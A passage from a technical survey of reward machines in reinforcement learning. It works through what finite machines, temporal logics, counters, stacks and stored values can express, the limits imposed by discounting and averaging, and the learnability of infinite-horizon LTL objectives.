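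But someone still has to supply a labelling function for every new environment, and the machine is useless without one. Li and colleagues compare an agent that lacks one to an employee whose boss asks for "the *dax*" without explaining what a dax is. In a simulator, programmers can usually read the relevant facts from the simulator's own state. Recognising them in images is much harder. Li and colleagues therefore trained a labelling function on recorded runs in which each step was marked with the propositions that were true. The agent could then compute its own rewards for any machine that used those propositions, and it learned to carry out tasks that did not appear in the recordings. Combining a reward machine with a labelling function works as long as the labels are correct and the task depends only on events for which the designer has a proposition.

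## Which reward functions a finite machine can compute

A reward machine fails if its labels omit something that matters to the task. Even when the labels report every relevant event, the machine has only finitely many states in which to store what has happened. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can compute a history-based reward if and only if the reward depends only on the latest transition and on which of finitely many *regular expressions* the history matches.

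### Regular expressions and finite automata

A regular expression is a pattern for finite sequences of symbols. For the coffee task, let c stand for a step that takes the agent to the coffee machine, o for one that takes it to the office, d for one that breaks a decoration, and n for any other step. Each symbol is a pattern by itself, and three operations build larger patterns:

- *concatenation*: co matches c followed by o;
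- *union*: c|o matches either c or o;
- *repetition*: n* matches any number of n's in a row, including none.

The pattern (n|o)* c (n|c)* o matches a history exactly when the agent has just made its first delivery without breaking anything. The agent wanders, perhaps through the office, until it first reaches the coffee machine, then wanders, perhaps past the coffee machine again, until it reaches the office. The pattern does not contain d, so no history with a broken decoration matches. Giving a reward of 1 for histories that match and 0 for all others produces the same rewards as the reward machine for the coffee task, which has two non-terminal states.

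A *finite automaton* tests whether a sequence belongs to a given set. It has finitely many states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are *accepting*, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. By a classical theorem, regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets of sequences, the regular languages.

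A reward machine can compute a reward function exactly when the reward depends on the past only through which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. This follows from the equivalence of regular expressions and finite automata. Given such a reward function, one can build an automaton for each expression and run them all in parallel. They have finitely many combined states, and the combined state determines the reward for the next transition, so together they form a reward machine. Conversely, removing the rewards from a reward machine and making one state the only accepting state gives a finite automaton that accepts the histories leading to that state, so some regular expression describes those histories. Repeating this for every state gives a finite set of expressions, and the one that the history matches identifies the machine's current state, which determines the reward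 for the next transition.

### How many histories a machine must tell apart

Regular expressions are awkward for proving that a reward is out of reach, since one would have to rule out every possible collection of them. It is easier to count the histories that a machine must keep apart. Call two histories *equivalent* if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. This sorts all histories into classes. A reward machine exists if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest machine has exactly that many states. (Automata theorists know the version for accepting and rejecting sequences as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.)

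If two histories lead to the same state, the machine gives the same rewards after either one for any given continuation, so the histories are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states, which means the machine needs at least one state per class.

One state per class is also enough. The machine's states are the classes, and it starts in the class of the empty history. When an event follows a history h, the machine moves to the class of the extended history and outputs the reward the task assigns to that event after h. The choice of h within its class doesn't matter, because the event gets the same reward after equivalent histories, and those histories remain equivalent after the event.

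The coffee task has three classes: the agent has no coffee yet, it has coffee, or the task is over and all further rewards are 0. These correspond to the machine's two non-terminal states and its terminal state. This count assumes the reward may depend on the latest event as well as the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that machines that assign a single reward to each state sometimes need more states. The "exclusive or" machine would grow from three states to five, because it would need separate states for "took action 1 again" and "just changed to action 1", and likewise for action 2.

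### Even visits, repeated visits and returned boxes

Suppose a robot earns 1 at each step where its number of visits to a charging dock so far is even, and 0 otherwise. Two histories are equivalent if their visit counts are both even or both odd. An even history and an odd one are not equivalent, because a further step without a visit earns 1 after the even one and 0 after the odd one. The machine therefore needs exactly two states, however long the run. With v for a visit and n for any other step, the regular expression for the histories that earn 1 is (n* v n* v)* n*.

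If the robot instead earns 1 at every step once it has visited the dock at least k times, the machine needs k + 1 states, one for each count from 0 to k − 1 and one for k or more. No two of these states can be merged. If one history has i visits and another has j, with i < j ≤ k, we can extend both with k − j visits and then one step without a visit. That last step earns 1 after the second history, which now has k visits, and 0 after the first, which has fewer.

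Now suppose that the robot takes boxes from a store and puts them back, one per step, and presses a button when it has finished. It receives a reward of 1 for pressing the button if it has put back as many boxes as it took, and 0 otherwise. There is no limit on the number of boxes. No reward machine can compute this reward. Suppose there were one with m states, and consider the m + 1 histories in which the robot has taken 0, 1, 2, …, m boxes and put none back. There are more histories than states, so two of them, with i and j boxes taken and i < j, lead to the same state. If the robot now puts back i boxes and presses the button, it should receive 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. But the machine was in the same state and has read the same events since, so it gives the same reward in both cases.

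Letting the reward also depend on the environment's state does not help if the environment is finite. With n environment states and m machine states there are only nm combinations, so at least two of any nm + 1 histories end in the same environment state and the same machine state. In a deterministic environment, the same argument then applies. For example, if the environment records the number of missing boxes up to 50, a Markov reward is enough for up to 50 boxes but not for more.

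A finite reward machine cannot count without a bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues give "counting how many times a state has been reached" as an example of what reward machines cannot do. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) concludes that reward machines cannot solve any problem that involves such counting. That conclusion is too strong, since a machine with k + 1 states can count to k.

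If every run ends after a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories, so some reward machine can compute any given reward function. Whether anyone could build that machine depends on how many classes of histories it must distinguish. A reward that treats all histories differently needs a state for each, which means more than a million states for the cleaning robot's two actions and 20 steps. The box task needs only about twenty states, because the machine just has to store how many boxes are missing. If the agent must retrace its own path, ten moves in four directions give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths. A machine that reads only the moves must distinguish all of them, because each has a different correct way back.

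### Temporal logics and what they leave out

For complicated tasks, designers often prefer a temporal logic to an automaton or a regular expression. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Next f" is true if f holds one step later, "f until g" if f holds until g does, "eventually f" if f holds now or at some later step, and "always f" if f holds from now on. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses LTL to specify the bridge task from the Minecraft-like game: eventually the agent gets wood and eventually after that uses the factory, and eventually it gets iron and eventually after that uses the factory. The agent can get wood and iron in either order, but it must use the factory after getting both.

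LTL was designed for infinite runs, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that reward machines cannot express objectives over infinite runs. For rewards during a run, researchers use LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite traces. They give the reward at each step where the history so far satisfies the formula.

LTLf can express only some of the regular languages. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) explains that LTLf can describe exactly those sets of traces that have a *star-free* expression, which may use negation but not repetition. The standard example of what it cannot express is parity, such as whether the number of dock visits is even, which a two-state machine can track. Every LTLf formula has a number of repetitions of an event beyond which one more does not change whether the formula is true.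 A longer formula can raise this number but cannot remove it, while parity changes with every visit. LTLf can express "at least k visits" by nesting "eventually" k times. The past-time logic that Bacchus and colleagues used, with "previously" and "since", describes the same sets of finite traces as LTLf, so it cannot express parity either.

*Linear dynamic logic* on finite traces (LDLf) closes the gap by allowing regular expressions inside formulas. The formula ⟨ρ⟩f is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the expression ρ and f holds where that stretch ends. Since "true" matches any single step, ⟨(true; true)*⟩end is true exactly when moving two steps at a time leads to the end of the trace, which means that its length is even. LDLf and plain regular expressions both cover all the regular languages, but Brafman and colleagues prefer LDLf because regular expressions have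 no direct way to write "and" or "not", so combining several requirements is laborious.

Few designers will want to reward parity, and for most tasks the practical advantage of LDLf is brevity. In an example from Brafman and colleagues, a physician should repeatedly check a patient and then update the record, and should upload the records to a server occasionally and always at the end. If a, b and c stand for checking, updating and uploading, the LDLf formula is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end. An equivalent LTLf formula exists if only one activity can happen at a time, but it needs five separate conditions. Li and colleagues note that reward machines cover both LTLf and regular expressions, so a reward machine can implement the reward whichever language the designer chooses.

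### Translating formulas into machines

Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common form into which one can translate all these languages, so that a learning algorithm for reward machines works for every one of them. As with past-time logic, the designer pairs each formula with a number, and the numbers of all satisfied formulas add up. The translation has two stages:

1. Turn each formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
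2. Run all the automata in parallel. Each state of the reward machine is a combination of one state from every automaton. At each step, the machine pays the numbers of all the automata that have just entered or stayed in an accepting state.

Suppose the designer pairs a reward of 1 with "the number of dock visits is even" and a reward of 5 with "there have been at least three dock visits". The automata for these conditions have two and four states, which gives eight combinations, but only five can occur.

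| Visits so far | Even or odd | Progress towards three | Reward for a step without a visit | Reward for another visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 7, … | odd | done | 5 | 6 |
| 4, 6, 8, … | even | done | 6 | 5 |

No two rows have the same pair of rewards, so no two states are equivalent and the minimum is five. In general, Camacho and colleagues prove that automata with m₁, m₂, …, mₙ states give a reward machine with at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ states. The product can reach this bound when the formulas concern unrelated events, such as collecting items that the agent may pick up in any order.

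A single formula can cause a much larger increase at the first stage. The usual translation turns an LTLf or LDLf formula into a *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same symbol and accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. A reward machine must always have exactly one next state, so the translation then builds an automaton that tracks the set of all states the nondeterministic one could be in. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ such sets, which is a second exponential increase. Brafman and colleagues report that the result is usually manageable in practice. They also describe a method that computes each state only when a run reaches it, instead of building the full automaton in advance.

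Camacho and colleagues give the same doubly exponential bound for past-time logic, but a single exponential is enough. Whether "previously f" or "f since g" is true now depends only on the latest event and on which parts of the formula were true one step ago, so a machine can store one bit for each part and update all the bits at every step.

That single exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent was at the dock exactly ten steps ago. The past-time formula is just "previously" ten times followed by "at the dock". But the machine must store which of the last ten steps were visits to the dock, because each of them will determine a reward within the next ten steps, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A short specification can therefore require a large machine, even when the language is no more powerful than a reward machine.

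### Counters

For tasks like returning the boxes, researchers have given reward machines several forms of unbounded memory. The test with equivalent histories still applies, but it now counts complete memory contents, such as a machine state together with the value of a counter. A stronger machine needs at least as many possible memory contents as there are classes of equivalent histories. A finite description can now cover infinitely many memory contents.

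Bester and colleagues' *counting reward automaton* has finitely many states and a fixed number of counters. Each transition can raise or lower a counter by a constant, though not below zero, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. One counter is enough for the boxes. It goes up by 1 when the robot takes a box and down by 1 when the robot puts one back, and pressing the button gives a reward of 1 if the counter is at zero.

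In their own example, an agent on a grid must visit the letter A until it turns into B after N visits, then visit B, and then visit C exactly N times. Their automaton has one counter and two non-terminal states, one for counting up and one for counting down. In another task, the agent must collect a random amount of mail in an office, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The automaton for this task uses two counters and three non-terminal states, whatever the amount of mail, while a reward machine needs more states for each additional item it must be able to handle.

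With two or more counters, such an automaton can simulate any computer program, so it can express every reward computable from the history. But the agent must consider the counter values when it acts, which multiplies the number of situations it must learn to handle. Bester and colleagues keep this number finite by limiting the length of a run. In a run of 100 steps, two counters that change by at most 1 per step can have up to 101² = 10,201 combinations of values. For runs of limited length, the counters make the task much easier to write down but do not reduce what the agent has to distinguish. Its state must differ between any two histories that call for different rewards later, whether the difference is stored in a counter or in the state of an ordinary reward machine.

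### Stacks

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward machine a *stack*, a list where it can add and remove symbols only at the top. A machine with one stack can express more than a machine with one counter, but less than a machine with two counters. It can compute rewards based on *deterministic context-free languages*, the class that includes correctly nested brackets and most programming languages.

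A stack is well suited to retracing a path. In one maze task, the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by the same route in reverse. On the way to the treasure, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, the agent must make the opposite of the top move, which the machine then removes. If the last three moves were up, up and left, the top symbol is "left", so the agent must go right.

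The stack can hold any number of moves, but the agent's policy need not depend on all of them. Varricchione and colleagues distinguish policies that depend on the entire stack from policies that depend only on its top k symbols. After at most ten moves in four directions, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. A policy that depends only on the top symbol distinguishes five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. This gives a stack an advantage over automata with counters, because the machine stores the whole path to compute the reward while the agent learns a policy of almost the same size as without a stack.

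Varricchione and colleagues tested this on mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares, using Q-learning or a variant of it. They compared four agents, two with pushdown machines and two with counting automata.

| What the agent's policy depends on | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top symbol of the stack | solved | solved | solved |
| Entire stack | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Counter values, ordinary Q-learning | solved | not solved | not solved |
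| Counter values, learning for all possible values at once | not solved | not solved | not solved |

The comparison between the two pushdown agents is more informative, because they had the same machine and differed only in how much of the stack they could use. The counting automata were at a disadvantage because they had to encode the whole path as a single number in base 4. A transition can add only a fixed amount, so recording one move could take exponentially many operations. Episodes also had a real-time limit, which probably cut many of them short. On a task that only involves counting, the better of the two counting agents did about as well as the agent that used the top of the stack.

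Ignoring the rest of the stack can make an agent perform worse. In another experiment, the stack held one to five symbols for paint stains, and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents, from one that could use only the top symbol to one that could use all five. Each additional symbol improved the result, and only the agent with all five chose optimally. They show that the top k symbols are enough if situations that differ only further down the stack have the same value and the same optimal actions. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the situations only need to share an optimal action. In the maze, for example, a longer way back has a lower value if there is discounting, but the best next move is still the opposite of the top symbol.

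A policy that depends on only part of the stack can also work on longer tasks than those it was trained on. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries on a 20×20 grid, then tested them on eight. Agents that learned separate policies for the sub-tasks eventually completed all eight consistently, while those trained with ordinary Q-learning were improving but had not reached that point.

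All of these experiments limited the length of a run, so an ordinary reward machine could in principle have computed every reward. The results are therefore evidence that a stack is useful in practice, while the evidence that it is more powerful comes from the proofs. In one task with a simulated ball game, the stack held at most eight binary symbols, so it had no more than 511 possible contents. Yet the agent with the stack learned the task on both sizes of playing field, while an agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, was unreliable on the smaller field and failed on the larger one.

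### Stored values

Some tasks depend on a number that the agent encounters during the run. For example, a robot may have to move south as far as it moved north. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every possible distance. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) instead builds reward machines from a language for checking software while it runs. A specification in this language can store a value from an event in a variable, do arithmetic with it and use it in conditions. As events occur, the monitoring program rewrites the specification to describe what still has to happen, and this description serves as the machine's state.

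There can be infinitely many such descriptions, and then the usual guarantees that Q-learning converges no longer apply. Donnelly and colleagues show that their machines can express every reward that an ordinary reward machine can, and some that it cannot, such as a reward for observing A any number of times and then B the same number of times. They leave open exactly which rewards their machines can express.

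In the main experiment, the letter A on a grid gave the agent a number N between 1 and 10. The agent then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D exactly N times. Machines with stored values learned the task for all ten numbers. Counting automata learned it only for N up to 3, but the experimenters had built them to recognise only those numbers, a limit they acknowledge was arbitrary. A counting automaton built to recognise all ten numbers could represent the whole task, and so could an ordinary reward machine with 31 non-terminal states, one for before the agent has seen the number and ten for each of the three letters that follow. For N up to 3, machines with stored values learned faster than counting automata with ordinary Q-learning, but more slowly than counting automata that used each step to learn about all counter values at once. The experiment therefore shows that stored values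 save the designer from listing every case, but it doesn't show that this task requires them.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare the lengths of specifications for a task in which the agent observes A some number of times, then B, and must then go to C if it observed A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. With stored values, the specification has the same number of branches for every M. For ordinary reward machines, the number necessarily grows in proportion to M, because each count below M is a separate class. A counting automaton needs only a constant number of states. It can set its counter to M at the start and subtract 1 for each A until it reaches zero, so the counter is zero at B exactly when the agent has observed A at least M times. Donnelly and colleagues instead report growth in proportion to M for counting automata, on the grounds that these can only test whether a counter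 is zero, so their comparison overstates the advantage of stored values over counters.

### Noisy rewards and raw observations

Two other extensions change the machine's inputs or outputs without giving it more memory. *Stochastic* reward machines draw each reward from a probability distribution but still have deterministic transitions between states. Since only average rewards affect a policy's expected return, the test for equivalent histories still works if expected rewards replace rewards.

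The extension is useful when the agent has to infer the machine from experience. An algorithm for ordinary machines treats each random fluctuation in reward as the result of some earlier difference it missed, and adds states to account for it. In ten runs on the noisy gold and platinum task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, such an algorithm inferred ever larger machines until it ran out of time. The algorithm for stochastic machines learned an optimal policy, and the two did equally well on a version without noise. But the stochastic algorithm must be given in advance a limit on how far rewards can stray from their average, and the noise must be small enough not to hide real differences between rewards.

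*Symbolic* reward machines don't need a labelling function. Each transition has a condition on the raw observation, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3", where x is one of the agent's coordinates. This works even with infinitely many possible observations, as in a continuous version of the office. The conditions must come from a logic in which a program can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The program can then check that no two conditions in the same state conflict. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* also describes an algorithm that infers the machine, including boundaries such as the 2 and the 3, from observations and rewards alone.

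A symbolic machine has finitely many states and conditions, so an ordinary reward machine can replace it if the labelling function outputs which conditions are true. A symbolic machine therefore still cannot count without bound. It can also do less than the machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues now use, because its conditions, like the labels in their 2018 definition, depend only on the state the agent has just reached and not on the action it took. As a result, it cannot handle the "exclusive or" task unless the observation includes the last action.

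Zhou and Li earlier proposed machines, also called "symbolic reward machines", whose conditions and rewards can both depend on the entire run so far. The 2026 paper points out that such a machine hardly needs its states, because a single reward function of this kind can already express everything. The machine is then just a history-based reward, and it no longer gives the agent a small memory to add to its state.

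## Tasks that reward machines still cannot express

Counters and stacks help when a finite memory is too small, but some failures have other causes. However much of the past a reward takes into account, a policy's value is still an expected discounted sum of rewards. Discounting makes distant steps count for almost nothing, and the expectation averages over runs. Subramani and colleagues prove that, because of each of these operations, there are policy orderings that no reward machine can express.

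### Never leaving and almost never leaving

Suppose a robot starts in a room. At each step it stays or leaves, and once outside it cannot come back. Alice wants it never to leave. A robot that leaves with a fixed positive probability α at each step is certain to leave eventually, however small α is. Alice therefore ranks the policy that always stays above all others and treats the others as equally bad.

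The obvious reward is 1 for each step that begins in the room, which gives a policy the value 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)). With γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

| Chance of leaving per step | Probability of never leaving | Long-run average reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third columns match Alice's ranking. Under the LTL formula "always in the room", a policy's score is the probability in the second column. The *long-run average reward* is the limit of the expected reward per step over the first N steps as N grows. A robot with α = 0.001 spends about 1,000 steps in the room, so its average over a million steps is about 0.001, and its long-run average is 0.

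The discounted value doesn't jump in this way, and no choice of reward machine can make it jump. Let c be the size of the machine's largest reward. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹, the robot is still in the room after step t. In that case the machine has read the same transitions as for a robot that always stays, and it has given the same rewards. The two policies' expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 2c(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹). Adding up these differences with their discounts gives

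|J(leave with probability α) − J(stay)| ≤ 2cα / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))),

which shrinks to 0 as α does. If all the policies that leave had the same value v, staying would have to be worth v too, so Alice's top policy would tie with the rest. The argument does not use the fact that the machine's memory is finite, so it also rules out every history-based reward that stays within fixed bounds.

Alice's ranking is severe because she sees no difference between a robot that leaves at once and one that stays for 10,000 steps on average. The discounted ranking is arguably more sensible for a robot with a limited working life.

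Discounting can also make the wrong policy optimal, which is harder to dismiss. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study the task "eventually reach the goal" when the designer does not know the transition probabilities. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to a dead end. A slow route leads to a waiting area, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step. The slow route is certain to succeed eventually, so it is better for this task. But if reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the fast route has a value of 0.99 and the slow one only 0.09.

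A discount factor of 0.99999 would be just high enough to make the reward favour the slow route, but an even slower route would need a higher one. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine or history-based reward is right for all transition probabilities. If the agent could never leave the waiting area, the reward would have to favour the fast route by some margin. A tiny chance of leaving barely changes the discounted values, so the reward still favours the fast route, even though the slow one now always succeeds.

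### Thresholds and randomness

The second limit comes from averaging over runs. Suppose the agent makes one choice, between A and B, and takes A with probability p. Alice wants p to be at least one half and does not care how far above one half it is. If a run with A is worth u and a run with B is worth w, the policy's value is

J(p) = p·u + (1 − p)·w.

Alice prefers always taking A to always taking B, so u must be larger than w. But she is also indifferent between p = 1 and p = 1/2, which requires u = w. Subramani and colleagues use this contradiction to show that no method of assigning a number to each run and averaging can express her task. The result covers reward machines, LTL and long-run average reward. A designer can express the task by applying a function to the average J itself, such as one that returns 1 if J is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

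A reward machine also cannot rank a coin toss between A and B above both A and B, or below both, because J(1/2) lies halfway between J(0) and J(1). Such preferences are common in practice. Many algorithms add a term to the reward for the randomness of the agent's actions, an approach Subramani and colleagues call *regularised* reinforcement learning.

Both proofs use an agent that makes a single choice. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, a run contains some information about how random its policy is. The machine for the "exclusive or" task rewards each change of action. With γ = 0.9, a stationary policy that takes A with probability p has value 18p(1 − p) under this machine. This value is highest at p = 1/2, so among stationary policies the machine favours the most random one. But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, which is perfectly predictable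 and earns twice as much as the best stationary policy.

Repetition does not make the threshold task expressible. With a finite machine, the value in this environment is a ratio of two polynomials in p, and such a function cannot be constant when p is at least one half and lower when p is below one half.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues include these results in a comparison of 17 objective formalisms. In their framework, an objective ranks all the stationary policies of an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism *can express* another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The designer may choose a different objective for each environment, including a different discount factor. For all 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first formalism can express the second, and they show the results in a diagram with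 the more expressive formalisms higher up. Some formalisms are equivalent, which leaves eleven distinct levels of expressive power.

| Formalism | How it scores or ranks policies | Which others it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | expected discounted sum | none |
| Reward machines | expected discounted sum, with finite memory | Markov rewards |
| Long-run average reward | expected reward per step in the limit | none |
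| LTL | probability that a formula is true | none |
| Functions of runs (three equivalent formalisms) | average of any number assigned to each run | all of the above |
| Regularised rewards | Markov reward plus a term for the action probabilities | Markov rewards |
| Functions of one expected return | any function of a Markov reward's expected return | Markov rewards |
| Functions of occupancy measures (three equivalent formalisms) | any number assigned to each occupancy measure | all of the above |
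| Functions of policies | any number assigned to each policy | all of the above |
| Orderings of occupancy measures (three equivalent formalisms) | any ranking of occupancy measures | all of the above except functions of policies |
| Orderings of policies | any ranking at all | all |

Among the most expressive ways to specify a task, functions that assign each policy a number can separate two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Orderings of occupancy measures cannot do this, but they can express strict priority, which no numerical score can. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row and takes the preferred action with probability a at the first and b at the second. Alice ranks policies by a and uses b only to break ties. If a numerical score reproduced this ranking, then for each a the scores from b = 0 to b = 1 would span an interval of positive length, and the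 intervals for different values of a would not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of a but only countably many rational numbers. Reward machines also give each policy a numerical score, so they cannot express strict priority either.

The five formalisms most relevant in practice are reward machines, long-run average reward, LTL, regularised rewards and functions of one expected return. For any two of them, each can express tasks that the other cannot.

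| Compared with | Only the other formalism can express | Only a reward machine can express |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | "never leave", with all policies that leave tied | a strict ranking of three policies that each produce a single definite run |
| Long-run average reward | "never leave", with all policies that leave tied | a preference between two routes to the same final state |
| Regularised rewards | both certain choices better than a mixture | the "exclusive or" task |
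| Functions of one expected return | "at least one half", with no credit for more | "take each of three actions at some point" |

LTL fails to rank three such policies because a formula is either true or false of a run, so it can sort runs into only two groups. The last example in the table uses an environment with one state and three actions. A reward machine can store which actions the agent has taken and give a reward once it has taken all three. If the designer instead gives each action a different Markov reward and applies a function to the expected return, an agent that always takes the action with the middle reward gets the same score as some agent that mixes all three, because their expected returns are equal. Only the second agent completes the task. A similar pair of policies exists if two of the rewards are equal.

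Some of the comparison's positive results depend on methods that nobody could use in practice. Subramani and colleagues show that a function of a single Markov return can imitate any function of runs. They give every transition a different reward and make the discount factor so small that no two runs have the same return. The return then works like a decimal number whose digits list the run's transitions, and the function decodes it. For an environment with eight transitions, the discount factor has to be below 1/8. At 1/9, a standard 64-bit floating-point number can record about 16 steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the comparison with limits on precision, on the number of rewards, or on the functions allowed.

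They also do not determine how hard each formalism is to optimise. A designer can therefore use the diagram to rule out formalisms that cannot express the task, but not to choose among the rest.

### Policies that use the past

The comparison considers only stationary policies, which is a serious restriction for reward machines in particular because it excludes behaviour that depends on memory. Even the coffee route requires the agent to remember whether it has coffee.

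It also makes occupancy measures look more informative than they are. Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure always produce the same distribution over runs, and so every reward machine gives them the same value. As Subramani and colleagues point out, this is no longer true for policies that depend on history. In the "exclusive or" environment, consider three agents that all choose their first action by tossing a coin:

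- one then changes its action at every step;
- one then repeats its first action forever;
- one tosses the coin again at every step.

At any step, each of the three agents is equally likely to take either action, whatever state it is in. They therefore have the same occupancy measure, with a discounted weight of 2.5 for each action in each state. Yet the three-state machine for the task gives them values of 9, 0 and 4.5, because its rewards depend on the combination of consecutive actions.

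No ranking of occupancy measures can separate these agents, and neither can any combination of expected returns from any number of Markov rewards. So when policies may depend on history, reward machines can express orderings that a formalism near the top of the diagram cannot. Subramani and colleagues call this a significant departure from their main findings. Their table for history-dependent policies still has gaps, but every negative result for stationary policies carries over, because a formalism that cannot rank the stationary policies correctly cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them. The limits on "never leave" and on thresholds therefore remain.

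### Tasks that never end

Some objectives, such as "visit A infinitely often" or "visit a petrol station exactly once", concern an infinite run as a whole. A finite automaton can keep track of them, but it needs a different rule for accepting a run, because an infinite run has no last step. A *deterministic Rabin automaton* has one or more pairs of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it enters some state of the first set infinitely often and every state of the second only finitely often. For "visit A infinitely often", the automaton needs only two states, one for having just visited A and one for anything else, and it accepts a run if it enters the first infinitely often. The objectives that such automata can recognise are called *ω-regular*, and they include everything LTL can express.

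A reward machine could make the same state changes as the automaton, but no finite number of steps can determine whether the agent visits A infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, all the steps after the first thousand together carry less than 0.005% of the total weight.

A long-run average gives the early steps no weight, so one option is to combine it with a reward machine. For "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has reached the goal. The long-run average then equals the probability of reaching the goal, so this machine ranks all policies correctly, not only the best one.

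In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show that the machine's memory is essential, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a Markov reward, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits, because both averages are just the reward for staying away. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can separate these cases. It gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one, so a single visit changes the long-run average.

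Visiting A infinitely often is harder to express. The natural machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit, but an agent that visits A once every 100 steps satisfies the objective and averages only 0.01. Suppose the agent can instead take a gamble that puts it in A permanently with probability 0.9 and otherwise never lets it visit A again. The gamble averages 0.9, so the machine rewards it more than certain success. Alur and colleagues prove that every machine that reads only labels has this problem. During a long enough stretch without A, a finite machine must repeat a state and go into a cycle, so its average reward is almost the same as if A never came back.

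Le and colleagues avoid this problem by building the machine for a particular set of states and actions and letting it read transitions instead of labels. They first search the product of the environment and the automaton for *end components*, which are regions where the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state. A run almost surely satisfies the objective if and only if it settles in an end component that meets the automaton's acceptance rule.

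If the agent were rewarded just for being in such a region, it could stay in one part of the region and never visit A. The construction therefore selects smaller components in which each state has exactly one permitted action, and following those actions is certain to satisfy the objective. The agent gets a long-run average reward of 1 only if it eventually commits to one of these components. Le and colleagues first explain the method assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible, then remove that assumption.

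The result covers all ω-regular objectives and answers a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. It guarantees that any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective, but it does not establish how suboptimal policies compare. The designer also has to construct the machine again for each new set of states, which makes it harder to reuse.

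### What an agent can learn about infinite runs

The jump in value that discounting cannot reproduce also makes these objectives hard to learn. If the robot's "stay" action is perfectly reliable, always choosing it satisfies "never leave" with probability 1, but if the action fails once in a billion steps, that probability is 0. An agent that estimates the failure rate from experience cannot tell these cases apart in any reasonable time, yet a policy that is optimal in one may be the worst possible in the other.

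Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) determine exactly which LTL objectives avoid this problem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They require a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that after a number of samples fixed in advance, the agent must have a nearly optimal policy with high probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. They prove that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether the formula is true. "Stay in the room for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay in the room" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

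The proof uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the goal and which leads to a trap. In both, the agent waits in a state that either action leaves with probability p per step. Until the agent has seen a transition out of that state, it can only guess which action leads to the goal. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough.

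Discounting avoids the problem by making the choice unimportant. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and p is one in a million, the two actions differ in value by only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong is still nearly optimal.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives and found that all needed many more samples as p decreased. They describe several ways to weaken the requirement. The designer can set a deadline, supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities, or accept an agent that reports how good its policy is without guaranteeing any particular quality.

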